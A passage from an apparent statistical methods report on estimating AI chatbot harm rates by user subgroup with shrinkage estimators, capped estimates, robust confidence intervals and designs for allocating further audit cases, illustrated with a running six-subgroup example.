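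Chen's method lets both the target and the spread of the true values vary smoothly with the standard error. In simulations based on the same data, it achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in mean squared error for every measure. A common target achieved 70% on average, and as little as 40% for some measures. Hull and Kolesár describe a simpler version for large numbers of units, which sorts them into bins by precision and calculates a separate average and spread in each bin. Six or seven subgroups are too few for either method, so the evaluator would have to estimate the link between subgroup size and harm from other data.

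### Do groups with little data suffer more harm from AI?

The hospital data don't settle this for AI. Hospitals may improve with practice, but a chatbot doesn't treat someone better because an auditor has more cases like theirs. The number of cases could still be linked to the harm rate indirectly. If a language has few users, the chatbot's developers may also have had little training text and few safety tests in that language.

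To test this, an evaluator would need audited harm rates from real use for many languages, age bands or disabilities, and each group's share of use. There seem to be no such published measurements from 2025 or 2026. Attack tests that translate harmful requests into less common languages come closest, but they measure how a system responds to attackers rather than how often it harms ordinary users. The 185 reports of delusions and other harms linked to chatbots can't provide harm rates by age without user numbers. Disability is probably the hardest to study because logs seldom record it.

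There is some evidence that harm varies a lot between common and less common uses. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential far more often in Claude conversations about relationships than in those about software, which made up a large share of use. An overall rate would therefore be a poor target for conversations about relationships. But this evidence compares topics rather than groups of people, and an automated judge assigned the labels.

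Until better data exist, an evaluator shouldn't assume either that small groups have average harm rates or that they have higher ones. It is sensible to calculate the estimates with both kinds of target and audit more cases wherever the choice of target changes the decision. For G, the two estimates are 5.4% and 10.8%, so the evaluator would need more cases from G before deciding.

### When the log misses the worst harm

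Using the log as the target can cause a similar problem. If false alarms are rare, a log that records the same share of harms in every subgroup still ranks the subgroups correctly. But it can misrank them if it records a smaller share of harms in subgroups with higher harm rates. If the audited rates are right, F has twice D's harm rate, but the log records half as large a share of F's harms, so both have a logged rate of 3%. If the log recorded only one in ten harms in a subgroup with a true rate of 15%, that subgroup would have a logged rate of 1.5% and look safer than B. Shrinking toward this log would make the estimates worse than shrinking toward the pooled rate would.

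A log could easily cover some groups worse than others. People are unlikely to complain if they can't read the reporting form or if a chatbot has convinced them of a false belief. Sharma and colleagues studied ratings from users convinced in this way, but they didn't compare recording between groups of users, so their study doesn't show which groups a log covers worst.

If the evaluator plots each subgroup's gap between audit and log against its audited rate, the plot will tend to slope upward even if the log has the same bias everywhere. The gap is calculated from the audited rate, so if the auditors happen to find too many harms in F, both F's rate and its gap go up. In the running example, the gap's steady rise from 1 point for A to 9 for F is therefore not reliable evidence that the log's bias grows with the harm rate. The evaluator can avoid this problem by splitting the audit in half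 at random, taking the rates from one half and the gaps from the other.

A better test compares recording shares directly, using audited cases drawn from the log. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a share of 25% from one of 50%, the evaluator needs about 58 harms from F and 58 from the other subgroups. At the audited rates, finding that many means auditing about 480 cases from F and 1,200 from the other five subgroups combined. If an automated judge does the recording, it is easier to run the judge on known harmful conversations from each subgroup and count how many it flags. These conversations don't have to be a random sample of all use, as long as they resemble the harms that occur in that subgroup.

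If recording is weaker in F, the evaluator can leave out F's logged rate and shrink F toward the audit's average, which gives 10.2% by the James-Stein formula. The log then helps only with the subgroups it covers about equally well. The reason for leaving out F's logged rate should come from outside the audited gaps, such as the lack of a reporting form in F's language. An evaluator who drops the log wherever the gap is large will sometimes keep an audit result that is far off by chance.

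### Different harms in one rate

A harm rate can combine events with very different causes. Suppose the 24 harms in subgroups A to E were all insulting replies, while F's 12 consisted of six insults and six replies that encouraged self-harm. Using the total rate, the James-Stein formula keeps 71% of each subgroup's distance from the average. Applying it to each harm separately gives a different picture:

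| Harm | Average rate | Distance kept | F's audited rate | F's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 5% | 11% | 6% | 5.1% |
| Encouraging self-harm | 1% | 90% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Total, calculated as one rate | 6% | 71% | 12% | 10.2% |

The two separate estimates for F add up to 10.6%, so the total hardly changes. But the subgroups' insult rates differ by little more than noise, while their self-harm rates differ a great deal. Using 71% for both would keep too much noise in the insult estimates and remove too much of the real difference in the self-harm estimates. The total also hides the most important finding, that F's estimated rate of encouragement to self-harm is 5.5% while every other subgroup's is 0.1%.

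Stein's theorem applies even to unrelated quantities, so it covers a mix of different harms. But it concerns the sum of squared errors, which treats a one-percentage-point error in the rate of insults the same as one in the rate of encouraging self-harm, and an evaluator almost certainly cares more about the second.

The evaluator can test for this problem by calculating each harm's rate by subgroup and checking whether the rates rise and fall together. If they don't, one harm's rate is little help in estimating another's, and each should have its own target and amount of shrinkage. The evaluator can combine the estimates afterwards, giving severe harms more weight. Ash and colleagues likewise say that hospital models must be specific to a procedure or condition. But separating harms leaves fewer events of each kind, so evaluators should split by cause and severity only as far as the decision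 requires.

### A few very high rates

A common target may fit subgroups badly even when nothing is known about them beforehand. For example, 100 subgroups might have 20 audited cases each, with a true harm rate of 1% in 97 of them and 20% in the other three, whose inputs the system cannot interpret. The average rate would be about 1.6%, which is not the true rate in any subgroup.

Before the audit, the evaluator can't tell which three subgroups have the high rate, so the subgroups are exchangeable. The mistake is to assume that their rates are normally distributed, which makes the estimate a linear function of the audited rate. The best linear rule for these subgroups keeps 59% of the audited rate's distance from the average. The next table compares its estimates with those of someone who knows that there are two kinds of subgroup and how common each is.

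| Harms in 20 cases | Audited rate | Best straight-line rule | Two kinds of subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 15% | 9.5% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 12.5% | 19.9% |

A single harm is probably bad luck, so it barely changes the two-kind estimate. Three harms are very unlikely at a true rate of 1%, so the estimate jumps to 17.5%. The straight-line rule does badly in both cases because it has to use the same fraction for bad luck and for a real failure. Its estimate for a subgroup with three harms is just under the 10% threshold.

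A quick test is to remove the most extreme subgroup and estimate the spread again. Without F, the squared deviations of the other five audited rates in the running example add up to 14.8 squared points, less than the roughly 18 that noise alone would produce on average. All of the estimated variation between the six subgroups therefore depends on F. We would expect this if the other five shared a rate near 5% and F were a different kind of subgroup, but six subgroups are too few to establish that.

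With many subgroups, the evaluator can replace the normal distribution with a more flexible one. Ash and colleagues advised Medicare to evaluate such alternatives, including mixtures and the t-distribution. The t-distribution's thicker tails allow for occasional extreme values, so it moves them less. George and colleagues mention models that sort hospitals into clusters with identical death rates. But in the North Carolina school data, Hull and Kolesár found that elaborate methods gained very little once they had allowed for the link between precision and school quality. With only a few subgroups, capping how far any estimate can move is more practical than estimating the distribution's shape.

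### Too few harms for the usual formulas

If the evaluator calculates each audited rate's variance from that same rate, finding no harm in G gives a variance of zero. The empirical Bayes formula then treats G's 0% as exact and doesn't shrink it, even if the audit missed harm by chance. If the evaluator finds one harm, the variance is 90 squared points and the formula gives G's audited rate only 6% of the weight.

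The target can go wrong in the same way. Some methods calculate it as an average that gives more weight to precise rates. In the running example, A's low rate makes its estimated variance less than a fifth of F's, so A gets more than five times as much weight. The weighted average is 4.5%, although the auditors checked the same number of cases from every subgroup and found harm in 6% of them overall. Shrinking toward 4.5% would understate harm only because of how the variances were estimated.

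A rough warning sign is that the pooled rate predicts fewer than about five harms in a subgroup. For G, it predicts 0.6. The evaluator can also simulate audits using the real sample sizes and a plausible set of true rates, then check whether the method's estimates are too low on average for some class of subgroups.

As with the Green formulas, calculating every variance from the pooled rate removes most of the distortion. It brings the normal formula's estimate for G to 5.4%, matching the beta-binomial model. Modelling the counts directly is better still when nearly all of them are zero or one. Combining several audits also helps. Medicare pools three years of data for this reason, but Ash and colleagues warn that longer periods make changes harder to detect.

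Going back to the raw rates isn't a solution. As Ash and colleagues point out, a hospital with two heart-attack patients can only have an observed death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, although its true rate is very likely between 5% and 25%. But a good model for counts doesn't correct a bad target. Medicare's model already treated each death as a yes-or-no outcome, and it still made the small hospitals look average.

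## What can be said about a single subgroup after shrinkage?

Even with a good target, shrinkage can make the estimate for one subgroup worse while lowering the total error. An evaluator deciding what to do about that subgroup needs to know when this happens and how much worse the estimate can get.

### Which subgroups lose

Suppose a subgroup's true rate lies a distance d from the target, and its audited rate gets a weight of w. The shrunken estimate is less accurate than the audited rate when its variance plus its squared bias exceeds s²:

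w²s² + (1 − w)²d² > s²

which rearranges to d² > s²(1 + w)/(1 − w). Substituting the empirical Bayes weight, t²/(t² + s²), gives

d² > 2t² + s²

In the running example, the right-hand side is 2 × 5.96 + 5.64, or 17.6 squared points, so the break-even distance is about 4.2 points. The target is 6%, so shrinkage makes the estimate worse for any subgroup with a true rate above about 10.2% or below about 1.8%. The evaluator wants to find subgroups above the 10% limit, and shrinkage makes the estimates for nearly all of them less accurate.

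The next table gives the mean squared error, in squared points, for different true rates. It treats the target and the weight as fixed.

| True rate | Audited rate | Empirical Bayes (w = 0.51) | James-Stein (w = 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 5.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 12% | 5.6 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 15% | 5.6 | 20.6 | 9.7 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 47.8 | 19.5 |

If the true rates follow a normal distribution with the estimated spread, about 9% of subgroups lie beyond the break-even distance. Under that model, the share cannot exceed 16%, however noisy the audit is. Shrinkage therefore improves the estimates for most subgroups, but it worsens them for others, including those with the highest harm rates.

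The table slightly understates how well shrinkage performs at high true rates, because it uses the same sampling variance for every rate. An audited rate is noisier when the true rate is high, so shrinkage reduces its variance by more. When the variance is calculated from each true rate, the upper break-even point for the empirical Bayes weight rises from 10.2% to about 11.7%. The audited and shrunken estimates therefore have about the same mean squared error if F's true rate is 12%.

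The audited rate is more useful than the shrunken estimate for finding harm. When the true rate is 12%, the audited rate fails to exceed the evaluator's 10% limit in about 33% of audits, while the shrunken estimate fails to exceed it in about 69%. Mean squared error doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores the direction of an error and the limit.

### Acting on subgroup F

F's estimate is above or below the 10% limit depending on the method. The simplest rule is to choose one method and investigate F if that method's estimate exceeds 10%.

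That rule makes sense only if missing a harmed subgroup is about as bad as a false alarm. For AI harms, a miss is probably worse, because users continue to be harmed, while a false alarm usually means some extra auditing. Squared error also counts errors that don't affect decisions. If A's true rate is 2%, moving its estimate from 2% to 3.9% adds to the total error, but no sensible evaluator would treat A differently as a result.

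Suppose a miss costs c times as much as a false alarm, and P is the chance that the subgroup's true rate is above the limit. Investigating costs less on average when cP is greater than 1 − P, or

P > 1 / (1 + c)

For F, a rough value of P comes from treating each estimate as the centre of a normal distribution with variance ws². (For the beta-binomial model, the calculation uses the beta distribution instead.)

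| Method | Estimate for F | Chance that F's true rate exceeds 10% | Investigate if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 12.0% | 80% | 0.3 |
| James-Stein | 10.2% | 55% | 0.8 |
| Shrunk toward log + 3.5 | 9.7% | 43% | 1.3 |
| Beta-binomial | 9.1% | 31% | 2.2 |

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, all four methods lead to the decision to investigate only subgroup F. The evaluator doesn't have to settle which estimate is best, as long as a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm.

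This agreement doesn't extend to every method. The double-shrinkage estimator put F's harm rate at 7.7% when it used the corrected log and the pooled rate, and the same calculation gives only about a 2% chance that F's rate exceeds 10%. That 2% assumes the log is no worse for F than for the other subgroups, which the evaluator doubts. If the assumption is wrong, applying a cost ratio to the 2% won't correct the error.

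### Limiting how far an estimate can move

In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris proposed a compromise called the limited translation rule. The analyst shrinks every estimate as usual, but never moves one by more than a fixed number of standard errors. Most estimates are close enough to the target that the cap doesn't affect them, but it keeps the few that are far away from being shrunk too much.

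With a cap of one standard error, or 2.4 points, F's estimate can't fall below about 9.6%. The cap changes the empirical Bayes estimate, which would otherwise fall 2.9 points, to 9.1%, but not the James-Stein estimate, which moves only about 1.8 points.

The cap limits how much error shrinkage can add to any one subgroup's estimate. When the true rate is very far from the target, a capped estimate is off by one standard error on average and has the same variance as the audited rate, so its mean squared error is at most twice that of the audited rate. Without a cap, the error has no maximum, and in the table above it was more than eight times that of the audited rate at a true rate of 20%.

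The cap slightly increases total error. If the normal model is right, empirical Bayes cuts the expected error in the running example to 51% of the audit's, and a cap of one standard error raises that to 54%, losing about 5% of the reduction. Tighter caps lose more.

| Cap, in standard errors | Share of the error reduction kept | Largest possible error for one subgroup, relative to the audit's | Estimate for F |
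|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | No maximum | 9.1% |
| 1 | 95% | 2 times | 9.6% |
| 0.75 | 87% | 1.6 times | 10.2% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.25 times | 10.8% |

These figures are calculated as if the target and the weight were known, so with six subgroups they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a cap of about one standard error protects unusual subgroups from large errors while adding little to the average error. In the baseball data, the cap would have kept Roberto Clemente's estimate at about .33, much closer to the .346 he later hit than the uncapped .290.

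An evaluator should choose the cap before seeing the results, because the choice between 1 and 0.75 standard errors determines whether F's estimate is above or below 10%. The evaluator should also calculate the standard error from the pooled rate. F's own estimated standard error is 3.2 points, so a cap based on it would be larger than the shift the formula produces and would have no effect.

### Intervals that are right on average

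A cap makes the estimate for F safer without showing how uncertain it is. The natural interval to put around a shrunken estimate comes from the same normal model. Morris set out this approach in 1983. In its simplest form, the 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √w × s

For F, with w = 0.51, this runs from 5.7% to 12.4%. It is 28% shorter than the corresponding interval around the audited rate.

That precision is partly overstated because the evaluator had to estimate the weight. Morris proposed adding to the variance a term that grows with the subgroup's distance from the target. With the James-Stein weight and the average as the target, this correction raises F's variance from 4.0 to 6.0 squared points. The interval is then F's estimate plus or minus 4.8 points, slightly wider than the interval of plus or minus 4.7 points around the audited rate. With so few subgroups, shrinkage does not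 reduce the stated uncertainty about F, although it still shortens the interval for D, which is at the average.

Morris's interval also relies on the true rates following a normal distribution. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that when the rates aren't normally distributed, nominal 95% intervals may contain the true value only 74% of the time. Coverage can fall the most when the estimates move almost all the way to the target. If each estimate keeps at least 30% of its distance from the target, coverage falls by less than 5 percentage points. The running example meets that condition, but an audit with 10 cases per subgroup often wouldn't.

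Armstrong and colleagues' interval doesn't need the normal assumption. The bias of each shrunken estimate is unknown, but the typical size of the biases can be estimated from the data. Measured in standard errors of the shrunken estimates, their average square is s²/t². Of all the patterns of bias with that average square, Armstrong and colleagues find the one that would make the intervals miss most often, then widen the intervals until they have 95% coverage even in that worst case.

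In the running example, the shrunken estimate has a standard error of ws, or 1.2 points. The method multiplies this by about 3.2 instead of 1.96, which gives F an interval from 5.2% to 13.0%, 17% shorter than the audit's interval. However, the guarantee is for large numbers of subgroups, and Armstrong and colleagues tested the method with 100 to 500. In their simulations with normal errors, average coverage never fell below 91.8%, compared with 79.2% for the intervals that assume a normal distribution of true values. With skewed errors and only ten observations per unit, the robust intervals' coverage fell as low as 87.8%. Audits of rare harms may have the same problem, because their counts are also skewed.

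### What average coverage leaves out

The 95% is the average coverage over all subgroups, not the coverage for each one. Again using the pooled variance, the robust interval would contain F's true rate in only about 78% of audits if that rate is 12%, and in about 34% if it is 15%. Coverage drops below 95% once a subgroup's true rate is more than about 3.8 points from the target, close to the 4.2 points at which shrinkage starts to make its estimate less accurate. Armstrong and colleagues found that these two distances are close across the whole range of weights, so the intervals are least reliable for the subgroups with the worst estimates.

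They defend average coverage by arguing that anyone who uses shrinkage has already chosen good performance across the whole set of estimates over protection for each one. That argument is reasonable for someone publishing hundreds of estimates to be read together. It is weaker for an evaluator trying to find the worst subgroup, because the intervals that miss the true rate are concentrated among the subgroups that matter most.

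The shorter intervals also help mainly with clearing subgroups. In the running example, the ordinary intervals are entirely below the 10% limit only for A and B, while the robust intervals are below it for A, B, C and D. Shrinkage pulls estimates toward a target below the limit, which makes it easier to conclude that a subgroup is safe and harder to conclude that it isn't. An evaluator who uses these intervals to clear subgroups is assuming that none of those subgroups is unusual.

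Rosenman and colleagues measured the problem in their double-shrinkage study of hormone therapy. They built robust intervals in the same way and checked them against the full trial. The intervals were roughly 15% to 50% shorter than those from the small trial alone, and the reduction was largest when there were many subgroups. Average coverage was 98% to 100% with a trial of 1,000 women and 93% to 99% with a trial of 8,000.

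Coverage of the worst subgroup was far lower. With 8,000 women in 30 subgroups, the four versions of the method gave the following results.

| Version | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Moment matching, first | 95% | 44% |
| Moment matching, second | 95% | 48% |
| Maximum likelihood | 93% | 9% |
| Unbiased risk estimate | 93% | 25% |

The maximum-likelihood version had 61% lower total squared error than the trial alone, and its average coverage was nearly right. But in one subgroup, its interval missed the reference value 91% of the time, a failure that the averages alone gave no reason to suspect.

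A log can shorten F's interval substantially only if the evaluator accepts a weaker guarantee about F or has outside evidence that limits the log's bias there. Rosenman and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that when the size of the bias is unknown, biased data can't shorten ordinary confidence intervals. Those intervals must cover each true value at the stated rate, so they have to allow for the possibility that the biased source is badly wrong for the subgroup in question. Armstrong and colleagues note that even without a second source, no method that guarantees 95% coverage for each subgroup can make the usual interval more than 15% shorter on average.

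An evaluator can strengthen the coverage promise for known classes of subgroup. For example, if coverage may be worse for small subgroups, the evaluator can include size in the model that sets the shrinkage target. The robust method is then designed to give 95% average coverage among subgroups of a given size. This works for any characteristic the evaluator can record, but it doesn't protect a subgroup that is unusual for an unknown reason.

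### Publishing and testing the results

If a report gives only shrunken rates, readers can't tell whether a subgroup looks average because its own data show that it is or because it has almost no data, as on Hospital Compare. It is better to publish both the audited and shrunken rates, with the number of cases. For F, the entry could read "12 harms in 100 audited cases (12%, interval 6.4–20.0%); 9.1% after shrinkage toward the pooled rate of 6%". Readers can then see how much of the shrunken rate comes from F's own users, and they can redo the calculation with another target.

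The shrunken rates are useful for describing the overall pattern and choosing which subgroups to examine first. Any claim about one subgroup should be based on its own audited cases, because that evidence doesn't depend on how similar the other subgroups are or how well the log works.

The existing audit supports very few such claims. It doesn't show that F exceeds the limit, and with a standard correction for testing six subgroups at once (Holm's method), only A is clearly under 10% at the 5% level. The evaluator therefore has to decide whether to require proof of harm, which would leave all six subgroups alone, or proof of safety, which would keep five under review.

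Tests on small samples can be unreliable. In Adu Bonsu's simulations, an audit procedure for comparing the accuracy of two models detected a difference in 60.6% of subgroups of 25 patients, even though the models were equally accurate. The usual large-sample confidence intervals covered the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients and about 95% with 100 or more. For harm counts, exact binomial tests avoid most of these problems, but 10 cases still provide little information.

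Picking out F because it has the highest audited rate creates another bias. If all six subgroups had a true rate of 6%, the highest of the six audited rates would still average about 9%. Armstrong and colleagues point out that both ordinary and shrunken intervals lose their stated coverage when an analyst looks only at the units with the most extreme results. They derive a correction, but it requires estimating the whole distribution of results, which isn't possible with six subgroups. The simplest remedy is to draw new cases from F and test those separately, leaving out the 100 used to pick it.

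Collecting new data also helps because a subgroup's ranking may not hold up in other data. Adu Bonsu compared the ranking of the 158 patient subgroups with the size of the models' disagreement in a separate part of the data, and the rank correlation was only 0.03. Adu Bonsu recommends responding to a high-priority subgroup by collecting more data, using shrinkage as an interim measure, or restricting the model's use until further evaluation. For F, an evaluator who thought the harm was severe could restrict the system first and collect the data afterwards.

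### Where the next audited cases should go

Once there is money for more audited cases, the evaluator must divide them among the subgroups. Rosenman and Miratrix (2023), in *Designing experiments toward shrinkage estimation*, studied the equivalent problem for a medical trial whose results the analyst will later shrink toward those of an observational study. They compared an equal split with three other designs:

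- Neyman allocation takes more cases from subgroups whose outcomes vary more in the observational data.
- The "naïve" design assumes that the observational data are unbiased and looks for the split with the lowest expected error after shrinkage. A computer search moves cases between groups until no further move helps.
- The robust design does the same, but assumes the worst bias that a chosen limit allows.

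The naïve assumption affects only the design. If it is wrong, the trial is less efficient than it could have been, but its estimates are still unbiased.

They tested the designs on simulated trials of 1,000 people in 12 subgroups, with a biased observational study of 20,000. The table gives each design's total error as a percentage of the error from an equally divided trial without shrinkage. Each of the three columns is for a different pattern of treatment effects across the subgroups.

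| Design and estimator | Constant effects | Linear effects | Quadratic effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, shrinkage | 64% | 81% | 47% |
| Neyman, no shrinkage | 91% | 93% | 88% |
| Neyman, shrinkage | 58% | 74% | 43% |
| Naïve, shrinkage | 58% | 73% | 43% |
| Best robust design, shrinkage | 57% | 74% | 43% |

Shrinkage provided most of the gain, and a better split added 4 to 8 percentage points. Neyman allocation did nearly as well as the more elaborate designs, so an evaluator can probably use it instead of searching for a better design.

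Rosenman and Miratrix also recommend limiting how unevenly cases are split across subgroups. One limit is a minimum number of cases in each subgroup, which they set at 30 per treatment arm when planning a trial with the hormone-therapy data. Another keeps the trial accurate enough to analyse without the observational data, in case the people who commissioned it later reject shrinkage. Both limits suit harm audits, because any claim about a single subgroup should rest on the audit alone. In the hormone-therapy plan, the naïve design took many cases away from subgroups whose outcomes varied little and relied on shrinkage to improve their estimates. The robust design moved back toward an equal split as the assumed bias grew.

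All these designs minimise total squared error, so they don't direct cases to the subgroup whose status matters most. Suppose the evaluator in the running example can audit 600 more cases. Neyman allocation, based on the audited rates, assigns 142 to F and 61 to A, although more cases from A are unlikely to change any decision. If F's true rate is 12%, 142 new cases give only about a one-in-five chance of showing that it exceeds 10%. Taking all 600 from F raises that chance to about one half.

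Auditing new cases only from F would leave C, D and E unresolved. A reasonable plan is to take most of the new cases from F, divide the rest among C, D and E, and add none from A. If the auditors work in batches, they can reallocate the remaining cases as results come in, as long as they use a test that allows for repeated looks at the data.
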